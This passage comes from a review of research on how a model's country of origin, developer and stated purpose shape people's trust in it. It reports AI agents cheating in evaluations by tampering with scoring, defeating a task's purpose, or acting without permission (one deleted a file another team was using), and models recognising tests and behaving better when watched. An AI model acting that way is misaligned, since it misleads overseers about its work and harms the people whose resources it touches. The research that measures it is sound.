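### Differences within a country and within a company

Knowing a model's country of origin is useful only if models from that country are more like each other than like models from elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, collected the scores of eight models on a Stanford benchmark that tests whether models refuse requests that laws or company policies treat as risky. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the five American models scored 0.93, 0.90, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.40, and the three Chinese models scored 0.79, 0.55 and 0.48.

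The American models average 0.74 and the Chinese models 0.61. The American model scores higher in 10 of the 15 possible pairs of one American and one Chinese model. Choosing by country is therefore better than choosing at random on this benchmark, but it would often lead to the worse model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek's R1 scored above Grok-4, from the American company xAI.

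The scores also give a rough idea of how strong a prior based on country should be. A Beta distribution with the same average and spread as the three Chinese scores would be worth about eight outputs, and one based on the five American scores would be worth about three. These figures are imprecise because they come from so few models, and refusing risky requests is a different skill from writing accurate letters. Still, by this measure, the two users in the earlier example, whose priors were worth 20 outputs, put too much weight on where the model came from.

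A developer's name can be just as unreliable. The security company Gray Swan tests whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat when they have the opportunity. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or does something it had no permission to do. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

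InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the four open-weight models in the test, from the American company NVIDIA and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. All four cheated more often than Google's best model and less often than its worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest rate in the test. A company that chose Gemini 3.8 Flash to avoid Chinese AI would therefore have got a model that cheated more than any of the Chinese models tested. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

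The exact figures are uncertain because the test has only 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. But neither problem could plausibly explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points between two Google models.

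A developer's models don't always vary this much. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the institute's hacking tests, three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Differences that small could easily be chance, so testing one of those models would have given a good idea of what to expect from the next. Knowing only that the developer was American would have been much less useful. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get round the safeguards of four leading models, all from American developers, and the estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

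For most purposes, the exact version of a model is a better guide to whether to trust it than its developer, and the developer is a better guide than the country. Because the three overlap, someone who knows how a version performs on a relevant test can learn little more from its country of origin, except about faults the test couldn't detect.

### When a prior becomes a prejudice

A user who distrusts a model because of its origin may be relying on a prior or on a prejudice. The two can look identical at first, but only a prior changes with evidence. The distrusting user in the earlier example initially expected only 50% accuracy, which was far too low, but after 500 outputs their estimate was within 1.5 points of the trusting user's.

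A user can be prejudiced and still take some account of the evidence. Suppose another user also starts with Beta(10, 10) but treats half of the model's right answers as luck, while counting every mistake in full. After 500 outputs with 450 right, this user expects an accuracy of 80%. After 5,000 outputs the estimate is still below 82%, and it will never get much higher, even though the model is right 90% of the time. The user would feel open-minded because they had raised their estimate many times.

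One way to detect a double standard is to ask whether the same result would count equally for a model from somewhere else. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have quickly become almost as likely as American ones to notice when someone is testing them. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, so a good result deserves less confidence. But it is a double standard to dismiss a Chinese model's good results for this reason while accepting those of an American model that also recognises tests.

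Worries about hidden faults are harder to judge because ordinary use can't refute them, since a fault may exist that hasn't appeared yet. It helps to ask what evidence would change the person's mind. An employee who fears that letters are leaving the country might accept a record of the company's network traffic, and one who fears political bias might accept a test on political topics. If no evidence would change the person's mind, the worry no longer depends on anything about the model.

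Beliefs about a whole country's developers should also change with evidence. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly done this before, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). One delayed release is weak evidence of how safe the model is, and the researcher's employer works on AI safety in China. But a person who believes that Chinese developers never withhold anything for safety reasons should now be less sure.

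Prejudice can also favour a model. Suppose the trusting user, who started with Beta(18, 2), excuses half of the model's mistakes as bad luck or unclear instructions. After 500 outputs with 50 mistakes, this user would expect an error rate of 5.5%, when the true rate is 10%. An overseer who thinks errors are about half as common as they really are has less reason to look for them, and colleagues may be slow to object because the model comes from a trusted source.

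## Beliefs about the country a model comes from

Beliefs about a model's country are among the easiest origin beliefs to study because an experimenter can change them by changing a single word. In one experiment, calling a chatbot Chinese rather than American had no detectable effect on how much it changed people's minds. In another, the country of an AI fact-checker affected how much people believed the news it had flagged. The participants in both experiments were members of the public, not professional overseers.

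### The country-of-origin effect

Long before chatbots existed, marketing researchers were studying how a product's country of origin influences buyers, which they call the *country-of-origin effect*. Buyers may treat the country as evidence of quality, for example by assuming that a Swiss watch keeps good time. They may also feel warmly towards products from a country they identify with, or think that people should support their own country's companies.

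People who treat a product's country of origin as evidence of quality may well prefer a foreign product, while loyalty usually favours a domestic one. Across four American studies, *National identity salience increases trust in national products* (2026) found that people trusted their country's products more when they were thinking about their national identity, partly because they favoured their own group. *Confidence and country* (2026) combined an American survey with two experiments in China. It found that people who felt confident about the economy had a stronger bias towards domestic products, apparently because they identified more with their country. When confidence was low, some appeals to buy local still helped domestic products, but only those typical of the country, such as Chinese herbal tea.

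These motives should affect different kinds of trust in an AI model. Respect for a country's technology should raise functionality trust in its models, while seeing the country as a rival may lower human-like trust. The comparison with shopping is limited, though, because the insurance employee didn't choose the model and can't return it.

### What people tell pollsters

People can think a country leads in AI without trusting its models. Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. The majorities may be exaggerated, since the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives a figure of "at least 40%" for Canada, Britain and France. Respondents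 trusted their own country's models most, followed by Japan's and then America's. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. Public First did not poll in China, so the results don't show how Chinese people rate their own country's models.

Most of the people who said they distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Like the engineering students who used AI they thought was bad at maths, they may have had no better option.

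Americans also separate ability from trust, so those who distrust a Chinese chatbot don't necessarily think it works badly. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure.

Other polls measure trust in governments rather than in models. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% of adults across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Trust in people's own governments was slightly higher, at 55%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), which reported on the same survey. But trust in a regulator is a poor measure of trust in a model, because a person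 could doubt that the US government has any control over OpenAI and still believe ChatGPT's answers.

Website traffic shows what people use rather than what they say. In the World Bank working paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) found that 69% of visits to Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, came from Europe. More than 90% of visits to some Chinese tools, such as Doubao, came from China. People may use these products because they are domestic, because they work well in the local language, or because foreign ones are hard to access. The traffic data are less reliable for China because the company that supplies them has little data on what people do through Chinese search engines. Only about a third of DeepSeek's users came from East Asia, so its Chinese origin had not stopped it from becoming popular elsewhere.

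Some people want their government to restrict foreign technology whether or not they use it themselves. Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* reports a pilot experiment in which 199 Americans read about either AI or electric vehicles and said whether the government should restrict or encourage the technology's use. Foreign ownership lowered support by 0.58 points, about half a standard deviation. A second version of the analysis gave a smaller estimate, 0.39, which could have been due to chance. The results were also inconsistent on whether people preferred technology from friendly countries to technology from competitors. Support for restrictions may not reduce reliance, since an insurance employee could want the government to restrict Chinese AI and still approve every letter that a Chinese model drafts.

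### A debate with an "American" or "Chinese" chatbot

Liu and colleagues tested whether distrust of a country's AI makes people harder to persuade. In April 2026, 403 American participants each rated their agreement with one of two statements on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, which left no neutral option. The political statement was "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security", and the other was "Social Media Makes People Stupid".

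Participants then read about "DiscoveryAI" or "ZhengheAI". The description mentioned the model's country of origin three times and presented the model as an example of that country's advanced technology. After rating their trust in the model, participants debated with it for three rounds. They had to write at least ten words each time and could not paste in text. Both models were actually GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever position the participant had taken.

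On a scale where higher numbers meant views closer to the chatbot's, the average attitude score rose from 25.4 to 35.8. Some of this change may not have been persuasion, because the study had no control group that gave its opinion twice without a debate in between. A few participants may have changed their answers to be polite, or because their first answer had been more extreme than their usual opinion. Still, this would have affected both groups, and the label made no detectable difference to the average change.

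The Chinese label modestly lowered human-like trust, by 0.26 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the American model would give the higher score about 57% of the time. The label did not change functionality trust, as one would expect if Americans think China is at least as good at AI as the United States.

This modest difference in trust may be larger than it would be in everyday use. Before reading about the model, participants had answered questions about whether other people gave their nation enough recognition. If thinking about national identity makes people trust domestic products more, as the marketing studies suggest, these questions could have made the chatbot's nationality matter more than usual. They would also have made the label more likely to affect persuasion, which makes it more striking that no such effect appeared.

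#### What participants wrote

The researchers tested whether participants argued harder against a chatbot they thought was Chinese, which might happen even among people who said they had changed their minds. Another model, GPT-5.5, scored all 1,209 of the participants' messages without being told which label each person had seen. On a 100-point scale, the messages moved about nine points closer to the chatbot's position with each round, with no detectable difference between labels. Participants conceded points about equally often to both chatbots. Only ten messages disparaged the AI or its origin, four to the "American" chatbot and six to the "Chinese" one.

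These scores are an imperfect check because they correlated only modestly with the changes people reported themselves. Participants made slightly fewer counter-arguments against the "Chinese" chatbot, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, and sounded slightly angrier with it. Neither difference remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the data don't rule out either one.

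The groups were also uneven. There were 543 messages under the American label and 666 under the Chinese one. At three per person, that makes 181 and 222 people. Random assignment would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 20. The gap could also have come from excluding 40 people who couldn't recall the chatbot's name or country. If the groups were equal at first, almost all of those 40 must have been in the American group, perhaps because its chatbot's name, "DiscoveryAI", is forgettable. That would have made the groups less comparable, though probably not by enough to hide a large effect.

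#### The political topic

The evidence that the label made no difference is weaker for surveillance than for social media. The Bayes factor was 3.5 for surveillance and 14 for social media, so someone who started at 50% would end up about 78% sure of no difference on surveillance and 93% sure on social media. The Bayes factor for surveillance implies a difference between the labels of about 0.24 standard deviations, not much smaller than the difference in human-like trust, but it doesn't show the direction. But participants' messages moved slightly further towards the "Chinese" chatbot's position than the "American" one's, so the messages give no sign that people resisted the "Chinese" chatbot.

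Among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those with more functionality trust changed their minds more, and those with more human-like trust changed them less. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see a foreign AI as sincere may become wary of it because they think it is sincerely committed to its makers' values. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and present it only as a hypothesis. The two kinds of trust are probably correlated, and a regression can give closely correlated measures opposite signs even when neither has the effect it appears to have.

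#### Collective narcissism

The researchers expected the Chinese label to matter most to people high in *collective narcissism*, the belief that one's group is exceptional and that outsiders don't give it enough credit. A typical item on the scale is "My national group deserves special treatment." They reasoned that such people would be quick to see a rival country's chatbot as a threat.

People high in collective narcissism changed their minds less than others, but the gap was about the same whether the chatbot was labelled "American" or "Chinese". Collective narcissism also didn't alter the label's effect on trust. The Bayes factors for these comparisons were between about 16 and 20 in favour of no difference. Perhaps these people changed their minds less because people who think highly of their country also tend to think highly of their own opinions. On this evidence, an employer who wants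 overseers with no bias against foreign models would learn little from asking whether they are fiercely patriotic.

#### What the debate could not test

China had no obvious stake in either topic. A chatbot that argued for China's claim to Taiwan might have made people think harder about who built it. GPT-4o was also polite throughout, and the researchers suspect that a chatbot's nationality would matter more if it seemed manipulative. They contrast their result with an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in which Americans found a chatbot less persuasive when they believed it had a partisan bias. A political party may provoke stronger feelings than a foreign country.

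Doubts might also have grown or faded over a longer relationship. Participants rated their trust only before the debate, so it is unknown whether those who doubted "ZhengheAI" still did at the end. After the debate, they rated the two chatbots about equally objective, but the data were slightly too imprecise to establish that the ratings were equivalent.

The main limitation in applying this experiment to the insurance employee is that the debates had no correct answers. Whether social media makes people stupid is partly a matter of opinion, so a participant who moved ten points was neither right nor wrong to do so. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a label affects how well people detect errors, such as a wrong deadline in a letter.

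### A warning from a fact-checker

Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, studied 139 people in Singapore, who first rated four health stories, two of them fake, designed to look like social media posts. Participants then saw one of the fake posts again with a red triangle and a message saying that either a "U.S.-based AI model" or a "China-based AI model" had marked it as fake. The message gave no company name and no reasons.

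The warning lowered the fake post's average credibility rating from 4.32 out of 5 to 1.54. The country made a difference of about 0.32 points, roughly a ninth of the total drop. The article doesn't give separate averages for the two countries, but the discussion implies that the American label worked better, since it contrasts America's open media with China's regulated media.

Chua and Han report that the difference arose because participants found one fact-checker more credible than the other. About half of the difference, 0.16 points, was statistically linked to credibility. They conclude that credibility explains the whole effect because the remaining half was not statistically significant, but that half was almost as large and could easily be real in a study this small. Participants rated the fact-checker's credibility after rating the news, so some may have decided that the post was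 false and only then concluded that the fact-checker must be credible.

Some of the statistics contain errors. The article gives a p-value below 0.001 for the effect of the country, but the other figures imply about 0.003, which is still strong evidence against chance. The effect also appeared to depend on how much people cared about the news topic, but the printed estimate, 0.173, lies outside its confidence interval (−0.065 to −0.280). A missing minus sign would explain this. Knowing more about AI made no clear difference.

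Every warning in the experiment was correct, so participants who gave less weight to one country's fact-checker relied on it less than they should have, at least in this case. But without false warnings, it is impossible to tell whether the label changed people's ability to distinguish correct warnings from false ones or only how readily they believed any warning. In a workplace, the same reaction could lead an overseer to dismiss a correct alert from a foreign system. If the system often raised false alarms, the reaction might instead keep her from believing too many of them.

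### Content about one's own country

Across four studies, *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) found that consumers were more willing to adopt content from a domestic AI when the content was about their own country, because they believed domestic AI handles domestic matters better. This preference was weaker when there had been an effort to adapt the foreign AI to the local market. Consumers had no preference when the content was about a foreign country.

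The Shanghai office worker who wanted her data to stay in China also told interviewers for Melbourne Asia Review that foreign AI couldn't speak Chinese "in the deeper sense". This is a belief about competence, so functionality trust may depend on country for some tasks even though it was equal in the debate experiment. A general question about whether a chatbot works well could easily miss this belief, because she might still have rated a foreign model highly for a task like translating an invoice.

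The belief that a model understands its home country especially well can be wrong, though it has some basis. A developer may have more text about its own country and more staff who can spot mistakes in it. However, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) measured how closely several models matched American and Chinese culture, and all of them, including the two from DeepSeek, were closer to American culture. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 moved closer to Chinese culture when the researchers wrote to them in Chinese or told them to take a Chinese perspective, but DeepSeek's models did not adapt in this way. Someone who chose DeepSeek for its understanding of Chinese values might have done better with an American model and a well-written instruction.

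Cultural values are only one part of what a model needs to get right, and DeepSeek may still be more accurate about Chinese tax law, for example. For an insurer, the practical danger is that an employee checks letters about local law less carefully because a domestic company built the model, even though legal mistakes in those letters could do the most harm.

In China, news about technology may also shape how people judge foreign AI. In Edmund Cheng's *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, an analysis of social media found that stories about foreign sanctions on a Chinese hardware company later influenced discussion of a foreign AI system. People talked about a domestic AI system in terms of breakthroughs and national pride. In a survey experiment, messages that presented technology as a national threat made participants feel less positive about the foreign system. *ChatGPT, A New Battlefield of Techno-Nationalism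 in China*, an earlier conference abstract by Dong, Walker and colleagues (2025), similarly reported that people who saw ChatGPT as part of a contest between nations reacted to more than its abilities.

Cheng's project also includes an experiment that attributes the same model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. The open-source label provides a comparison that can help show whether people favour their own country or mark down the rival. The abstract concludes that people judge AI partly by its geopolitical identity, but it gives no effect sizes and doesn't report this experiment's results separately.

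### Trust in the government behind a model

A person who thinks about a model's country may be thinking about that country's government. Huang and colleagues asked 405 respondents in China questions such as whether the officials responsible for AI were trustworthy. They compare trust in institutions to a prism that makes the same product look different to different users.

DeepSeek scored higher than ChatGPT on competence mainly among people who trusted the government's handling of AI, as it did on affective trust. Among people with low trust, DeepSeek scored 3.36 out of 5 for competence and ChatGPT scored 3.38. Among those with high trust, DeepSeek scored 3.81 and ChatGPT scored 3.62.

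People who trusted the government more also trusted ChatGPT more, although the Chinese government neither made it nor promotes it. This may be because some respondents trust most things or tend to agree with survey statements. Trust in DeepSeek rose more than trust in ChatGPT did, by about 0.2 points for competence and 0.3 for affective trust, and only this difference suggests that people connected DeepSeek with the government. Respondents with little trust in the government rated the two products' competence almost equally and felt slightly warmer towards DeepSeek, although Huang and colleagues argue that such people may turn to foreign AI because it seems more independent.

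The survey also left out people who refused to use foreign AI, whose answers would have been especially informative. To take part, respondents had to have used both a Chinese and an international product in the previous three months. The survey ran from February to April 2025, soon after DeepSeek had become world-famous, so some of the enthusiasm may have been temporary.

Differences between individuals may matter more than differences between countries. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* found, in a survey of attitudes to AI in public services, that optimism about government use of AI depended more on a person's own trust in institutions than on the overall level of trust in their country. The survey didn't cover foreign models, but it suggests that an employee's nationality may be a poor guide to how she feels about a model.

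Even one person's trust in a government can vary with the task. Seventeen of the 20 people interviewed in Shanghai preferred Chinese AI tools. A teacher said that choosing Doubao for her lessons felt "like supporting our own team", and a product manager used DeepSeek for company data but sometimes opened ChatGPT for more creative work. The graduate student who switched between DeepSeek and ChatGPT was right about where DeepSeek keeps data. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) notes that, according to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China. She trusted the Chinese state to keep her data from the Americans, but not with her complaints about her university. It is hard to see how she could have expressed this as a single rating of her trust in the government from 1 to 5.

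### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The surveys and polls asked only about trust, and if Liu and colleagues had done the same, their study would have looked like further evidence that people trust a rival country's AI less. But this difference can't explain why Chua and Han found an effect in Singapore, since they measured whether people believed a news story, which is a consequence of trusting the fact-checker and not just a rating of it. Both experiments relied on what participants said they believed, and neither observed a decision with real consequences.

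Chance may explain more. With 139 participants, the difference in Singapore works out to about 0.5 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.85. If the true effect were 0.26, the size of the American difference in human-like trust, an experiment this small would detect it only about a third of the time. Each time it did, it would overestimate the effect, because an observed difference must be at least 0.34 to be statistically significant. So the true effect in Singapore is probably smaller than the estimate.

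Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. In the debate experiment, persuasion differed between the labels by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Even if that difference favoured the American chatbot, two experiments measuring the same true effect would produce results this far apart only about one time in 25.

The made-up brands' lack of reputation is a weaker explanation. The survey in China did find a larger gap in affective trust between real products (0.38 standard deviations), but the gap for competence was only 0.13. The fact-checkers in Singapore had no brand, yet they produced the largest difference of any of these studies. People may even pay more attention to the country when a label shows nothing else.

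Asking people to compare models could also affect their answers. Huang and colleagues' respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT in the same survey, which encourages them to think about how the two differ. Participants in the American experiment each encountered only one chatbot. Employees whose company uses a single model are more like these participants, so surveys that ask people to compare countries may overstate how much employees think about where the model comes from while they work.

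The effect of participants' own nationality is harder to assess. Loyalty to one's country could account for the lower human-like trust that Americans gave a Chinese chatbot and for part of DeepSeek's advantage in China. It can't explain the result in Singapore, where both fact-checkers were foreign. People there seem to have used the country as evidence about the source, perhaps reasoning that an AI from a country with strict censorship is a poor judge of what is true. Chinese participants might also react differently from Americans because they are more enthusiastic about AI. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) describes an Edelman survey in which 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. But general enthusiasm would raise trust in both domestic and foreign models. The most direct test would have been to repeat Liu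 and colleagues' experiment in China, but they didn't have the money or time.

The most plausible explanation is that the tasks differed. The chatbot in the debate gave arguments, which participants could judge without knowing who had built it. The fact-checker gave only a verdict, so to judge it, people in Singapore could rely only on its being an AI, its American or Chinese origin, and what they already knew about the health claim. When an output comes with no reasons, its source makes up more of the evidence people have for judging it.

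The studies of domestic and foreign content fit this explanation only partly. Consumers could read the content and still preferred the domestic AI's version, though perhaps they couldn't tell whether it was accurate. An experiment could test the idea more directly by adding a short explanation to half of the fact-checker's warnings and making some of the warnings false. If the country mattered less when people could read the reasons, it should have little influence on the insurance employee when she compares a letter with the customer's file. Her colleague in the fraud department, who sees only a risk score, would have more reason to consider where the model came from and would find it harder to check whether the score was right.

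## Beliefs about the developer and its purposes

The insurance employee may know which country her model comes from but not whether a university, a start-up or the military built it. She may also have beliefs about what its makers wanted, such as helping people or selling subscriptions, and about whether they built it for insurance letters or for general use. Most research on such beliefs measures opinions, and very little of it involves people who check a model's output for a living.

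### Who built the model

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey of 2,000 Americans. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* reports that 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, 49% in the US military and 44% in well-known technology companies. Confidence varied much more between individual companies, with 44% having confidence in Microsoft to manage AI and only 18% in Facebook.

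Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between kinds of developer recently. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) compares products instead. Among consumers who ranked both products in a pair for trust, 59% put Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT, and 60% put ChatGPT above Google's Gemini. But only 592 people ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, while 1,081 ranked both ChatGPT and Gemini, so Claude's lead comes from a smaller group that may include many Claude users. Reputation also leads some people to trust a product without relying on it. Of those who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it, 54% placed it among their three most trusted platforms, and the equivalent figure for Gemini was 60%.

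Evidence about governments mostly concerns agencies that use AI rather than build it. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,200 people about AI in policing. Respondents preferred a local sheriff's use of AI to the FBI's, but their opinions didn't depend on whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use it well.

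Participants in Singapore also paid little attention to technical ability when they judged companies. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports a study in which 600 people graded imaginary AI companies. Each description covered five features: how much the company explained its technology, whether it considered society and listened to customers, whose standards it followed, what data it used, and how many kinds of situation its technology could handle. Each feature had three levels, which gives 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40, and the researchers treated the first 13 as practice.

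A company with the worst level of every feature would get a grade of about 2.9, and one with the best level of every feature about 7.4. Giving full explanations rather than none accounted for 1.82 points of that difference. Considering society and taking customers' feedback into account added 1.52, and following international rather than internal standards added 0.62. Technology that could handle a variety of complex situations added only 0.14. When participants chose directly between two companies, 80% had more trust in one that fully explained its technology than in one whose technology could handle more situations.

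A feature usually appears more important when researchers vary it over a wider range. Here, the worst level of explanation was none at all, but even at its worst level, the technology could do its job in standard situations, so nobody had to grade a company whose product often failed. The results therefore don't show that people are indifferent to whether a product works.

Participants also never saw an explanation, only a sentence stating that the company provided one. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to evaluate the technology for them. That would be reasonable if experts did read the explanations, but a company could gain the extra trust even if no expert had read them.

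The experiment measured people's opinions of companies but not whether they would follow a trusted company's model. Prissé and colleagues cite research by Frank and Otterbring (2023) in which consumers who trusted a real company more were also more willing to adopt its AI services. That finding is closer to reliance, but it concerns intentions rather than behaviour.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI models judged identical texts with and without real brand names attached. Gemini preferred its own texts 45% of the time when they were unlabeled, 11% when they were labeled "Gemini", and 51% when they were labeled "Claude". This should worry a company that uses one model to check another. Nobody seems to have run the same test on people and recorded weight of advice or overrides, so the effect of a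 real brand on a human overseer is unknown.

### What the developer wanted

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2023) tested whether a chatbot's supposed motives affect how people see it. The researchers asked 310 people to try a mental health companion and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. One group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about users, and a third that it was manipulative. According to Scientific American, the third group's description said the chatbot would act nice only to sell a service, a motive people would normally attribute to a company.

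About half of the participants talked to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 and gave their own opinion of its motives.

| Average rating of GPT-3 | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, by what participants had read | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| Effective at giving advice, by what participants had read | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
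| Trustworthy, by what participants concluded | 4.37 | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| Effective at giving advice, by what participants concluded | 3.43 | 2.13 | 4.73 |

The top two rows are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers randomly assigned what each person read. The larger gaps in the bottom two rows may be partly due to people's experiences shaping their beliefs, since someone who had a frustrating conversation could decide afterwards that the chatbot was manipulative.

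The warning about manipulation seems to have lowered human-like trust but not functionality trust. People who read it found the chatbot less trustworthy than the "no motives" group did, but rated its advice about equally effective. The caring description raised ratings of the chatbot's advice as well. Each group had only about 50 people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

People were also more likely to believe the flattering description. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who read that the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those who read that it was manipulative.

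The other participants talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, and the description they had read hardly affected their ratings, even when it was kind. All three groups rated its trustworthiness at about 2 out of 7 and agreed that it often said things that made no sense.

The experiment measured participants' opinions, their intention to recommend the chatbot to a friend, and one kind of behaviour, the tone of their conversations. Participants who concluded that GPT-3 was manipulative sent increasingly negative messages, and its replies also became more negative. A user's suspicion may therefore change the chatbot's replies in ways that seem to confirm the suspicion. This couldn't happen to the insurance employee, who receives finished letters, but it could happen to a colleague who writes the requests.

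### Influence when people know the purpose

An exact replication doesn't seem to exist, but in several experiments from 2026, researchers told people a chatbot's purpose and then measured how much the chatbot influenced them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. All of them learned that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. Among participants given no further information, views moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Another group also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and an order to hide its aim, and their views moved only 6.3 points.

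The study measured self-reported opinions, and people who have just read that a chatbot will try to persuade them may be reluctant to report that it succeeded. A smaller change in opinion is also not necessarily better, because the chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, and some of the arguments people resisted may have been good.

Warnings had less effect when people made real choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book to keep, with help from a chatbot that promoted a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. Without a warning, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 55.5% when the researchers warned participants and marked the promoted books "Sponsored". The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 percentage points. The promoted books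 were no worse than the others on average, so following the chatbot may have done participants little harm.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which following bad advice cost participants money. They invested a small sum in one of two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. For any given investment, one fund always paid more than the other, though this was hard to see. A chatbot promoted one of the funds at random. Some investors read only that the chatbot was an AI adviser. Others read that their bank provided it and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on the investor's choice. They didn't learn which fund would earn the bonus.

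Without advice, 63.7% of investors picked the better fund. This rose to 87.2% when the neutral chatbot promoted that fund and 90.0% when the bank's chatbot did. When the neutral and bank chatbots promoted the worse fund, only 34.4% and 35.2% of investors, respectively, picked the better one. So investors relied on the bank's chatbot about as much as on the neutral one, whether the advice was good or bad.

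If choosing the other fund counts as rejecting the advice, these figures give a d-prime of 0.73 for the neutral chatbot and 0.90 for the bank's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The criterion was similar, at 0.77 and 0.83. Knowing about the bonus therefore had no detectable effect on how well investors distinguished good advice from bad or how readily they overrode it. The experiment could still have missed a modest benefit. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the bank label might have raised the share of investors choosing the better one by up to about nine percentage points.

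The results may differ partly because the British participants read exactly what the chatbot would argue for. Greubel and colleagues' investors knew only that somebody had an interest in their choice, which gave them no reason to prefer either fund. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the book buyers could see which titles were sponsored. Perhaps they were used to advertising and didn't mind it, whereas an order to hide a political aim looks dishonest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment can't show which of these mattered.

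Results may also depend on what a study measures. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which warnings that a chatbot tended to flatter users lowered trust in it slightly but had limited effect on its influence.

### Whether the developer built it for the task

Companies often sell a general-purpose model under a specialist name, such as "legal assistant" or "claims expert". *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested whether such a description makes advice more credible. The researchers showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice, such as whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol or whether to go to hospital with chest discomfort. Depending on the group, the adviser was a licensed human nurse, an "AI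 nurse" custom-trained with medical data, or ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose AI not built for clinical use.

Participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 on a five-point scale, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. The specialist description did not make the AI nurse's advice more credible than ChatGPT's, and the margins of error allow an advantage of at most about 0.06 points. On a four-point scale for whether the fictional patient should take the advice, the AI nurse scored 3.20 and ChatGPT 3.22. This second rating is still an opinion, because participants were judging what someone else should do rather than following the advice themselves.

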